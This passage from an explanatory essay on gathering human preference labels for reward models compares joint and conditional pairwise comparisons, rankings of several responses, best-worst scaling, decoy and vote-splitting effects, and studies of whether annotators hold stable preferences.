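The second part covers prompts whose responses vary in quality by different amounts. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 for one prompt and 3 for another. The difference in quality between two responses has a standard deviation of √2 × 1 (1.41) if both answer the first prompt and √2 × 3 (4.24) if both answer the second, for an average of 2.83. If the responses answer different prompts, the standard deviation is √(1² + 3²), or 3.16, so the joint comparison again has the larger typical difference. Accuracy also improves less with each further increase in the difference, so the very large differences under the second prompt don't make up for the small ones under the first.

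The proof assumes that scores follow the same symmetric, single-peaked shape for every prompt, such as a bell curve, although the centre and width can vary. It also assumes that accuracy rises with the difference in quality, but by less and less, as it does in the formula above. These assumptions seem reasonable as approximations. Two others are more doubtful:

- All responses have a true score on one common scale, whatever prompt they answer.
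- Annotators are equally sharp in both formats, so their accuracy depends only on the size of the difference.

The second assumption conflicts with the main argument for conditional comparisons, which is that a shared prompt makes the job easier.

### How much sharpness can fall

We can compare the gain from larger differences with the loss from lower sharpness. Suppose the true difference between two responses to the same prompt is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and β is 1. Averaging the accuracy formula over all such pairs gives 67.5% correct labels.

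Now suppose that quality varies as much between prompts as it does within them. The two sources of variation add up, so the variance of the difference is 2 for joint comparisons, and the share of correct labels rises to 72.5%. (The percentages come from Sun and colleagues, who attach 67.5% to a variance of 1 in the quality of single responses. By their own formula, the difference between two such responses would have a variance of 2, so the figures fit the variance of the difference.)

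A fall in sharpness can cancel this gain. Doubling the variance makes the typical difference √2 times as large. If β falls by a factor of √2, from 1 to 0.71, βΔ is the same as before, and annotators again label 67.5% of pairs correctly. If β falls further, joint comparisons produce more wrong labels than conditional ones.

| Share of variation in quality that lies between prompts | Correct labels in conditional comparisons | Correct labels in joint comparisons, if equally sharp | Fall in sharpness that cancels the gain |
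|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 0% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 72.5% | 29% |
| 75% | 67.5% | 77.8% | 50% |
| 90% | 67.5% | 84.3% | 68% |

The result depends heavily on how much quality really varies between prompts, which differs widely between datasets. In HelpSteer, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that 26% of the variation in human ratings lay between prompts. At that level, a 14% fall in sharpness would cancel the gain. Random errors in the ratings make this share look too small. After correcting for them, the researchers estimated it at 32% to 55%, in which case it would take a fall of 18% to 33% to cancel the gain. In HelpSteer2, the share was close to zero, so joint comparisons would have almost no advantage.

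At the other extreme, Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores, so sharpness could fall by 56% before the gain disappeared. But the responses to each prompt probably varied less than usual, because they came from a few closely related Llama models, and two came from the same model with the same instructions.

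### The simulations

Sun and colleagues also tested joint comparisons in simulations. They used about 42,000 training prompts from each of two datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. Six language models wrote ten responses to each prompt. The models were Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without extra training on example answers.

The researchers labelled the comparisons with an existing reward model, known as a golden reward model because they treated its scores as the truth. To imitate human mistakes, they flipped some of its choices at random, using the accuracy formula with β = 1. They trained small reward models on either 40,000 conditional or 40,000 joint comparisons. For each of about 2,300 test prompts per dataset, a trained reward model picked the best of 500 responses, and the golden reward model scored its choice.

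The researchers tried three ways of choosing the responses:

| Responses used for each prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Two at random | Joint comparisons produced better reward models |
| The two middle-ranked of ten (similar quality) | Conditional comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model, and joint comparisons did much better |
| The best and worst of ten (diverse quality) | Joint comparisons had little advantage, but did no clear harm |

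Joint comparisons helped most when the responses to each prompt were close in quality, as the theory predicts. Random pairs were nearly as close as the middle-ranked ones, so developers who sample two responses in the usual way may often get pairs that are close in quality. They can't simply switch to the best and worst of ten responses, because finding those already requires a good reward model.

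The test also rules out the objection that the offset cancels. The offset doesn't affect which of 500 responses to one prompt is picked as best, so the joint comparisons must have improved the ranking of responses to the same prompt.

However, no people took part in the simulations. A golden reward model can compare a list of fruit with advice about sunburn as easily as it compares two lists of fruit, because it only subtracts one score from another. The researchers also ran the test with fewer labels and with β = 10, but they always gave both formats the same β, so they assumed that joint and conditional judgements are equally sharp and couldn't test whether they are. A fairer simulation might have used β = 1 for conditional comparisons and 0.7 or 0.5 for joint ones. Bansal and colleagues asked people to make joint comparisons, and a later section covers how consistently they answered.

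A second weakness of using a golden reward model is that its scores may not be comparable across prompts. If it was trained only on conditional comparisons, as is common, its training included no comparisons between responses to different prompts. The simulation still treated its score differences across prompts as true, and the same model graded the results. A human annotator might agree with the model about every pair of responses to the same prompt but disagree about whether B is better than D.

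### Correct labels and informative labels

A correct label isn't always useful. Shen and colleagues give the example of a chess match between a world champion and a beginner. Everyone can predict the winner, so we learn little from the result about how good either player is.

They measure usefulness with Fisher information, a statistical measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. In the simplest case, a reward model has one feature, such as completeness, and has to learn how much weight to give it. The information from one comparison is then

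information = d² · p(1 − p)

where d is the difference in the feature and p is the chance that the first response wins. The second part, p(1 − p), is highest when the outcome is a toss-up. The first part is highest when the responses are very different. If the true weight is 1, a difference of 1 gives 0.20, a difference of 2.4 gives the maximum of about 0.44, and a difference of 5 gives only 0.17. At the maximum, the better response wins 92% of the time.

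The larger differences in joint comparisons therefore help up to a point. The typical differences in the worked example are well below 2.4, so making them larger should help. With sharper annotators or more varied prompts, many joint comparisons could become too easy to be worth collecting. Sun and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from another part of their theory and recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

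With millions of possible comparisons, a developer can look for informative ones. Shen and colleagues simulated this with eight methods of choosing which comparisons to label. In each round, they used one method to pick between 125 and 1,000 of 20,000 candidate comparisons, labelled those with a golden reward model, and retrained the reward model. In most cases, reward models learned more from the same number of labels when the comparisons were joint.

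The largest improvement came with a method that picks the comparisons closest to a toss-up. Two responses to the same prompt are often close to a toss-up because they are nearly identical, so labelling them provides little information. Two responses to different prompts can have similar scores for different reasons, so labelling them is probably more informative. The labels again came from a reward model that distinguished between responses equally well in both formats.

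### Better responses or easier prompts

The extra correct labels from joint comparisons may largely reflect differences in prompt difficulty. Suppose a model answers half of its prompts correctly 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Two answers to the same prompt differ in correctness in 18% of cases, while two answers to randomly chosen prompts differ in 50% of cases. Joint comparisons therefore provide far more pairs with one right and one wrong answer. But in about four-fifths of those pairs, the annotator is choosing a right answer to an easy prompt over a wrong answer to a hard one.

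The same thing happens in the worked example, where 72.5% of joint labels favoured the response of higher quality. Part of that quality comes from the prompt. About 65% of joint labels favoured the response that was further above the average for its own prompt, slightly lower than the 67.5% for conditional comparisons, so all of the extra correct labels come from differences between prompts.

Landesberg's study shows how misleading such differences can be. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of the 5,000 prompts. Across all the responses, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but the correlation was only 0.27 within prompts. When Landesberg used the scores to pick the best of the four responses, they achieved only 21% of the possible improvement over a random pick. GPT-5 was fairly good at recognising which prompts had good responses overall, but this didn't help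 it choose between responses to the same prompt. (Many of its scores were also tied, which made the choice harder.)

Labels that reflect differences between prompts can still be useful for training. Suppose every response to one prompt is rude and every response to another is polite. A reward model can learn that rudeness is bad from joint comparisons across these prompts, but not from conditional comparisons within them. It can then apply this to a new prompt that has both rude and polite responses. This probably explains why joint comparisons helped in the simulations even though the test only involved choosing between responses to the same prompt.

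But a reward model can also learn a false pattern from joint comparisons. If easy prompts tend to get short answers, short answers will win many joint comparisons, and the reward model may start to prefer them on hard prompts too. This can't happen in a conditional comparison, because both answers are to the same prompt.

The instructions to annotators also matter. "Which response serves its own prompt better?" could mean which one leaves its user better off, or which one is closer to the best possible answer. A partial answer to a very hard question might lose on the first reading but win on the second. Two careful annotators could disagree just because they read the question differently, and the offsets that a reward model learns would depend on which reading they chose.

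One possible compromise is to compare responses to similar prompts. Shen and colleagues note that changing a single word of a prompt without changing its meaning probably leaves the responses comparable. Annotators would find this almost as simple as a conditional comparison, and neither response would have a much easier prompt. The responses would also differ less in quality, so most of the gain in correct labels would disappear, but developers could still use prompts that have only one response.

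## The case for ranking several responses at once

Like conditional comparison, set ranking uses a single prompt, but the annotator ranks more than two responses. Its main attraction is a lower cost per comparison, because a ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Ranking four responses gives 6 pairs, and ranking nine gives 36.

Suppose a prompt takes 20 seconds to read and each response takes 40. An annotator who compares four responses in six separate pairs spends 600 seconds reading, while one who ranks all four together spends 180. Of the 420 seconds saved, 320 come from reading each response once instead of three times, and 100 come from reading the prompt once instead of six times.

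Few developers would pay for all six comparisons separately. They could instead split the four responses into two pairs, which would take 200 seconds of reading. Ranking all four would give them six pairs for about the same effort. But those six pairs hold less information than six separate choices, because once an annotator has put the first response above the second, the second above the third and the third above the fourth, the other three pairs follow. Annotators also need time to decide where each response belongs, and this probably takes longer as the set grows.

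### Rankings in InstructGPT

Four-way comparisons go back at least to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which used them alongside pairwise comparisons to evaluate models. The best-known example of ranking several responses at once is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe how they trained it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

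For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and, to speed up the work, gave them four to nine responses to each prompt. The contractors first scored each response separately from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. They then ranked all the responses. OpenAI encouraged ties between responses of similar quality but dropped the tied pairs before training. About 33,000 prompts ranked this way produce roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before removing ties.

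The annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The researchers had selected them partly for agreeing with the researchers' own rankings, but a second group, hired without a screening test, agreed more often (77.3%). In an earlier project, where researchers compared summaries in pairs, they agreed with each other 73% of the time. The projects used different material and different people, so these similar figures don't show whether ranking raises or lowers agreement.

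Ouyang and colleagues also found that they had to keep the pairs from one ranking together during training. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning that it learned the peculiarities of its training examples and got worse at predicting new choices. Each response in a set of nine appears in eight pairs, so when the pairs are shuffled, the model has eight chances to memorise it. One mistake can also affect several pairs, since an annotator who misreads the best response and puts it last gets all eight of its pairs wrong.

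The researchers therefore treated each ranking as one training example, and averaged the loss over its pairs. For nine responses,

loss = −(1/36) · (sum of log P(winner over loser) over the 36 pairs)

A ranking of nine then has no more weight than a ranking of four. The reward model also scores each response only once and uses the same nine scores for all 36 pairs. This reduced the compute needed for training, and the reward model predicted new choices much better. But it also means that 36 pairs from one ranking are far less useful than 36 pairs from different prompts.

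### What recent datasets do

Developers and researchers now collect preferences in several formats. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five annotators compared two responses to each prompt, each from a different model. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) had people in five countries pick their favourite of four responses. Their dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 of these choices.

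The four responses were deliberately made different. When four responses were sampled from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, on average, included one that reflected traditional values. Asking a single model to write four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. A larger set doesn't help if it lacks the kind of response an annotator would have preferred.

Picking a favourite from four responses settles three of the six pairs. The favourite beats the other three, but their order remains unknown. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy, turned 3,144 such choices from Community Alignment into 9,432 pairs.

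Researchers studying people's values still use full rankings. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 1,000 people to rank four responses to prompts on contested subjects. In a follow-up, 982 people ranked three responses, and the researchers split the rankings into pairs, leaving out ties. OpenAI also had people rank four responses when it sought public views on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave.

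| Dataset | Task | Pairs per answer |
|---|---|---|
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Compare two responses | 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pick the best of four | 3 |
| Hitzig and colleagues, first study | Rank four | 6 |
| Hitzig and colleagues, follow-up | Rank three | 3 |

None of these datasets uses sets of nine, and Zhang and colleagues describe four as the usual maximum. One likely reason is that responses have become longer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds to compare two long responses to a difficult query. When they also marked the passages they liked and disliked, the average rose only to 455 seconds, which suggests that they spent most of the time reading carefully. At that pace, ranking nine responses would take about half an hour.

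### Best-worst scaling

A developer can get most of the information in a ranking of four responses by asking an annotator which is best and which is worst. This method, called best-worst scaling, dates from 1991. Suppose the fruit prompt has a fourth response, F ("pear, plum, mango"), and the annotator picks A as the best and C as the worst.

- A beats B, C and F.
- B and F both beat C.
- Only the order of B and F remains unknown.

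The two answers settle five of the six pairs. The method is less efficient for larger sets:

| Question | Pairs settled in a set of four | Pairs settled in a set of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Which is best? | 3 of 6 | 8 of 36 |
| Which are best and worst? | 5 of 6 | 15 of 36 |
| What is the full order? | 6 of 6 | 36 of 36 |

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, tested the method on 3,207 English words and short phrases. They wanted to measure how positive or negative each one sounds, and proceeded in three steps:

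1. They drew 6,414 random sets of four terms, with each term in eight different sets.
2. Ten crowdworkers looked at each set and picked the most positive and the most negative term.
3. Each term's score was the share of times workers picked it as most positive, minus the share of times they picked it as most negative.

A term that appears in eight sets gets 80 judgements. If workers pick it as most positive 48 times and as most negative 8 times, its score is 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.5.

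For comparison, twenty workers rated each term from −4 to 4, so both methods used about 64,000 annotations. The researchers then split each method's annotations into two random halves, ranked the terms with each half, and measured the correlation between the two rankings. They averaged the correlation over 100 random splits. A correlation of 1 means both halves gave the same order.

| Terms | Number | Best-worst scaling | Rating |
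|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,207 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Single words | 1,621 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phrases with a negation | 444 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong" | 83 | 0.79 | 0.17 |

The advantage was small overall but large for phrases that are hard to place on a scale. Individual workers also rated inconsistently, giving a different score in 37% of cases when they rated 180 terms again a few minutes to a few days later.

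Best-worst scaling matched the 0.95 reliability of the ratings with about 10,000 annotations in each half instead of 32,000. However, each best-worst annotation involves reading four terms, so workers read about 38,000 terms to reach that reliability, compared with 32,000 for the ratings. The extra reading hardly matters with single words, but with long responses, where reading takes most of the time, it could cancel out the benefit of needing fewer annotations.

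The method also worked with longer texts. In *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related?*, Abdalla, Vishnubhotla and Mohammad (2021) showed workers four pairs of sentences and asked which pair was closest in meaning and which was furthest apart. Scores from two halves of the judgements had a correlation of 0.84, with about 16 judgements per item instead of 80. Because each item was a pair of sentences with its own subject matter, the task resembles a joint comparison more than a conditional one. But people may agree more about closeness in meaning than about which response they prefer.

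Neither study compared best-worst scaling with simple pairs. The scoring method also needs each item to appear in several sets, whereas a developer with four responses to a prompt usually has just one set. The developer can still train on the five pairs directly.

### Sets against pairs

A fair test would have people judge the same responses both in sets and in pairs, and record their time, agreement and ties. The studies that come closest used other material.

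Jang, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting*, had two technicians judge which of 50 brain scans were most spoiled by the patient's movement. The technicians did this both by comparing all 1,225 possible pairs and by using a sorting program that skips any comparison whose result follows from earlier ones.

| | All pairs | Sorting |
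|---|---|---|
| Comparisons per technician | 1,225 | 206 and 211 |
| Agreement between the technicians (intraclass correlation) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Time per comparison, more experienced technician | 1.2 s | 3.2 s |
| Total time, more experienced technician | 25.1 min | 10.6 min |

Sorting took less than half the time, and agreement rose slightly. The researchers suggest that people facing 1,225 comparisons hurry, which could explain the difference in agreement. The technicians could answer "no difference" with either method, but the researchers did not report how often they did. The sorting program also showed two scans at a time, so the study tests the value of building a single order, not of seeing everything together. Sorting would save much less time with four responses, because it takes up to five comparisons instead of the six needed to compare every pair.

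In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021) asked 720 crowdworkers to compare sets of items, such as four countries by population. Workers named only the top country in some questions and ranked all four in others, and they found the two formats about equally difficult. But their answers were roughly as accurate as random guesses, and ordering four country names takes much less reading than ranking four long responses.

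### Consistency that comes from the format

A ranking can't contain a cycle, because an annotator who puts A above B and B above C has also put A above C, even if they would have chosen C over A in a direct comparison. Separate pairwise choices can form a cycle, and random ones do so a quarter of the time with three responses and more often with larger sets. With four responses, only 24 of the 64 possible patterns of choices are free of cycles, and with nine, only about one in 190,000 is.

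A ranking cannot contain a cycle, so an annotator who orders responses at random looks perfectly coherent. Separate choices between pairs of responses would soon reveal the problem. But a developer who splits rankings into pairs will find no cycles within any annotator's answers to a prompt, however carelessly the annotator worked.

Careful annotators also produce cycles when responses are close in quality. Suppose an annotator has a stable order in mind and makes choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model, with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 for responses A, B and C. The annotator picks A over B and B over C 62% of the time each, and A over C 73% of the time. The chance of the cycle A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.62 × 0.62 × 0.27, or about 10%. The opposite cycle is equally likely, so about 21% of the annotator's sets of three choices form a cycle, entirely because of random error.

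The Plackett-Luce model shows what the same amount of error can do to a ranking. It treats ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best response from the whole set, then the best of the rest, and so on. If the scores are a, b and c, then

P(A, B, C) = e^a / (e^a + e^b + e^c) · e^b / (e^b + e^c)

With the scores above, the annotator puts A first 51% of the time and B second in 62% of those cases, so only 32% of rankings are in the correct order. The other 68% are wrong, but none contains a cycle.

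The lack of cycles could still reflect a real improvement. Someone who sees all the responses together may notice that their first impressions conflict and reconsider them. The ranking alone doesn't show whether this happened, so a researcher would need a repeat test to find out.

Similarly, if A ties with B and B ties with C in a ranking, then A ties with C. In separate comparisons, someone may see no difference between A and B or between B and C, but still prefer A to C because the two small differences add up to a noticeable one.

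### Decoys

A larger set can also change which of two responses an annotator prefers. Huber, Payne and Puto showed this in 1982 using choices between consumer products such as cars and beers. They started with two products with different advantages, then added a decoy that was clearly worse than one but not clearly worse than the other. Few people chose the decoy, but more people chose the product that was clearly better than it.

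Suppose an annotator slightly prefers a short answer to a thorough one. Adding a third response, just like the thorough answer except for a mistake, may make the thorough answer look better, and the annotator might then rank it first. A developer who splits this ranking into pairs would record that the thorough answer beat the short one, although the annotator would have chosen the short one if shown only those two.

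Models often produce several versions of the same answer, so sets like this could be common. But the original experiment used products with a few simple features, and the effect may be weaker for long texts.

The Plackett-Luce model doesn't allow for decoys. If A and B have scores a and b, the chance of choosing A from a set divided by the chance of choosing B is always e^a/e^b, whatever else is in the set. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

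### Dog, cat and feline

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) can fail even when everyone's preferences stay the same. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three guesses at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half the people like dogs and half like cats. The cat lovers don't care which word the guess uses, so they choose between "cat" and "feline" at random.

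| Options | Dog | Cat | Feline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat, what people choose | 50% | 50% | – |
| All three, what people choose | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| All three, what the model predicts from equal scores | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Suppose a developer trains a reward model only on choices among all three responses. People choose "dog" twice as often as "cat", because those who prefer cats split their choices between "cat" and the third response. The reward model therefore gives "dog" a score that is higher by ln 2, or 0.69, and predicts that 67% of people would choose "dog" over "cat", when only half would.

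Asking for full rankings can solve this problem, but only if the developer splits the rankings into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Dog lovers put "dog" first and cat lovers put it last, so "dog" is above "cat" in exactly half of the rankings. Fitting the Plackett-Luce model to the whole rankings instead produces an error in the opposite direction, because "dog" comes last so often.

| Training data | Predicted share choosing dog over cat |
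|---|---|
| Favourite of three | 67% |
| Full rankings, fitted with Plackett-Luce | 44% |
| Full rankings, split into pairs | 50% |

However, splitting rankings into pairs does not remove the effect of a decoy. A decoy changes how one person orders the same two responses, whereas the cat lovers never changed their view of dogs.

Xu and colleagues tested vote splitting with the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 gave short answers and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. The researchers had GPT-4 imitate annotators and asked it to look for an informative answer 70% of the time and a short one 30%. It picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whatever the size of the set.

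A reward model trained on 800 choices between one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer scored the GPT-4 answer higher in almost every test, and matched about 70% of the imitated choices. Another, trained on 800 choices between one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, tended to favour GPT-3.5, and its accuracy fell below 50%.

The reversal occurred because the three GPT-4 answers shared 70% of the choices, about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer got 30%. The experiment used only one prompt and no human annotators, but the same should happen whenever near-identical answers split the vote.

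Xu and colleagues also worked out how popular a style of response must be to avoid this. Suppose every response has one of two styles, and each person likes only one of them. A model writes the more popular style with probability q, and annotators pick their favourite from sets of K responses. Sets that contain only one style provide no information about which is better. In the rest, the popular style takes up an average share of

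F = (q − q^K) / (1 − q^K − (1 − q)^K)

The reward model gives a style the lower score if the share of people who prefer it is below a threshold. When 80% of the language model's responses are in that style, the threshold is 50% for pairs, 66% for sets of four and 77% for sets of nine. A style that 60% of people prefer would therefore win with pairs but lose with sets of four, where it competes mainly with other responses in the same style.

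### Reducing the weight of near-duplicates

Near-duplicates can distort a reward model even when annotators only compare pairs. If people have different tastes, a single set of scores may not fit all their choices. The usual training method ranks responses by their average win rate against all the others, so in that case adding copies of one response helps the responses that tend to beat it.

As a remedy, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose giving less weight to responses that resemble others. They represent each response as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response. In training, they multiply the loss for each comparison by the weights of both responses.

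Their example uses three points on a square with sides of length 1. They then add a fourth point, very close to the third:

| Point | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-duplicate | – | 0.395 |

The two similar points together have a weight of 0.42, only slightly more than the 0.375 that one of them had alone. The other weights barely change. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, with this method, adding a near-duplicate can change the scores only slightly if the duplicate is similar enough to the original.

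The researchers also tested the weights on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and imitated people who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the usual method, descriptions that mentioned romance scored highest at first, but those that mentioned art overtook them when the researchers added near-duplicates. With the weights, the scores stayed about the same.

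The proof behind the method assumes many comparisons between every pair of responses, but most responses in real datasets appear in only one comparison. The researchers suggest grouping similar responses to address this. They don't claim to know how common harmful near-duplicates are.

The weights would not fix the pet example either. The proof assumes that the data show how often people would choose each option in a direct comparison. If a developer builds pairs from people's favourites among three options, "dog" beats "cat" two times out of three, and reweighting those pairs does not change that proportion. The developer would have to collect full rankings or, like Zhang and colleagues, avoid putting near-identical responses in the same set.

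## The view that the question creates the preference

The arguments for conditional comparison, joint comparison and ranking all assume that an annotator already has a preference before being asked, and that some formats record it more accurately than others. Some researchers doubt this. If annotators often don't settle on a preference until they see the question, changing the format can change the preference itself.

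### Answers without opinions

Doubt that people hold opinions before they are asked goes back to opinion surveys. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, studied Americans who had answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Many people changed sides between interviews. Converse concluded that they had no real opinion and were answering more or less at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

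People who guess often repeat themselves by luck. Suppose 20 out of 100 people have a firm opinion and the other 80 flip a coin at each interview. At the second interview, about 40 of the coin-flippers change their answer and about 40 repeat it. So about 60 people look consistent, but only 20 of them have an opinion.

Converse used the third interview to check whether people who had changed their answers had changed their minds or were guessing. Those who had changed their minds should mostly keep their new answer, while guessers should split evenly between the old and new answers. On the question about power and housing, the answers matched the pattern expected from guessing.

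But people with a weak preference would also split evenly. Someone who picks A 80% of the time is as likely to answer A and then B as B and then A. When asked a third time, they repeat their latest answer 20% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second, which averages 50%. An even split can therefore rule out a lasting change of mind, but not a weak preference.

### Preferences made on the spot

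A second possibility is that people form a preference only while answering, from whatever the question makes prominent. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) calls these preferences constructed. Much of the evidence comes from the gambling experiments reported in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971). People first chose between two bets and later priced each one separately. They often chose the bet with the better chance of winning but put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize.

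One student, whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed afterwards, did this every time:

| | Bet A | Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible win | 1,600 points (31% chance) | 400 points (97% chance) |
| Possible loss | 150 points (69% chance) | 100 points (3% chance) |
| Average value | 385 points | 386 points |
| Times chosen, out of three | 0 | 3 |
| Prices the student gave | 500, 650, 550 | 400, 400, 400 |

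The usual explanation is that people who choose look mainly at the chance of winning, while people who set a price start from the size of the prize and don't adjust it enough. The student wasn't guessing, and would have given the same answer if asked again in either format. Yet the two formats gave opposite preferences, much as preferences in Hsee's work reversed depending on whether people saw the options together or separately. Slovic asks in what sense a preference exists if its direction depends on the method used to measure it.

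### Conflicting scores from the same person

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply both ideas to language models in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They sort annotators' answers into four categories and recommend a different treatment for each. Their examples are scores out of 100 that one person gave the same response on different occasions.

| Category | Example | Scores | Treatment |
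|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the annotator has no preference | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the annotator forms one on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact: the annotator is careless or confused | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
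| Genuine preference, even if not fully formed | A reply agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection can't be good | 63, 85 | Train on it |

The researchers looked for conflicting scores in two datasets. In PRISM, people chatted with language models and scored the responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. A program found pairs of similarly worded items that the same person had scored. The researchers called two scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, which is close to one standard deviation of the differences between a person's scores for similar items.

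| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of similar items | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistency rate of the median annotator | 56.4% | 36.7% |

Some of these differences are probably reasonable. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 had identical responses as well as identical prompts. In the other 71, the responses differed, and the person may have liked one more.

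The 56.4% is even less reliable. It seems to come from a larger pool of about 44,000 pairs, of which 55% were inconsistent. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 7,978 PRISM conversations in which people scored an average of 3.7 responses to the same opening prompt, which gives about 40,000 pairs of responses. If these make up most of the larger pool, the 56.4% largely measures how often people preferred one response to another.

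In PluriHarms, the similar items came from only seven pairs of prompts. Four of the pairs differed in ways the researchers thought should affect the score. In one pair, for example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and the other asked what personal details it records. These four pairs produced more than half of the 240 inconsistencies.

The other three pairs provide better evidence, because the two prompts in each pair asked for essentially the same thing. Even in these pairs, 29% of the differences were larger than 15 points and 17% were larger than 30. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version of it.

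### The 44 classified cases

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the four categories of inconsistency only to the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. They classified 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, 4 (9%) as measurement artefacts and 1 (2%) as a genuine preference.

These percentages describe only the 44 cases, which the researchers had selected for differing by at least 15 points, so 57% is not the share of non-attitudes among all annotations. The researchers didn't report how many identical items received similar scores, and they acknowledge that the sample can't show how common each category is.

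The classification also depended on their own view of what people could plausibly care about. They saw no reason to prefer one greeting to another, so they counted all 18 conflicts over greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes. But people in PRISM often scored several responses to the same prompt together. A plain greeting might get 100 next to three poor replies and 50 next to a warmer one, and that difference would reflect a constructed preference or even a sensible use of the scale.

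Both datasets also contain scores rather than comparisons. If an annotator becomes stricter over the day, one response's score may fall from 80 to 60 while a worse one's falls from 60 to 40. Both scores change by more than 15 points, but the annotator would choose the same response each time. Inconsistent scores can therefore exaggerate how inconsistent people would be in conditional comparisons.

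### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the less consistent annotators in PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They split the annotators into a more consistent and a less consistent half, repeatedly drew five people from each half and from the whole group, and compared the majority verdicts.

The verdict differed from the whole group's for 17 prompts when the researchers drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. They don't explain how these counts give 18.6%. If that percentage combines both counts, filtering out the less consistent half changed only about 11% of verdicts. Drawing from a random half would probably have changed some too, but they give no figure for that.

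Their measure of consistency didn't use repeated answers either. For each theme, such as privacy, they divided the variance of a person's scores by the variance expected for a random set of prompts that the person had scored. Someone who carefully separates minor privacy problems from serious ones could therefore look inconsistent. The change in verdicts shows that it matters whose scores a developer keeps, but it doesn't show that the people removed lacked real preferences.

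### Swapped choices

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested conditional comparisons by having fifty crowdworkers each pick the better response in 20 pairs of short responses. For ten of the pairs, Wu then showed them one response on a new page and asked why they had picked it. In four of those ten cases, Wu secretly showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that called it their choice.

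Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected by Wu's measure. This matches earlier experiments on "choice blindness", in which people often defended choices they hadn't made. But the reasons they gave were more mixed than the 91% suggests:

| Participant's explanation | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected that this wasn't their choice | 18 | 9.0% |
| Fitted the response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
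| Fitted the response they had rejected | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

Participants clearly defended the rejected response in only 42 explanations, those in the third row. The 69 in the second row suggest that people still remembered what they liked about their original choice. Some participants probably noticed a swap and said nothing, since nine who never objected during the task described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards.

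Failing to notice a swap also does not show that someone would choose differently. Wu swapped the responses after participants had chosen, and never asked them to choose again. Someone might prefer A every time they see A and B side by side, but fail to recognise B when it appears alone after a series of unfamiliar texts. Someone who picked A on a whim might remember it perfectly and still choose B another time.

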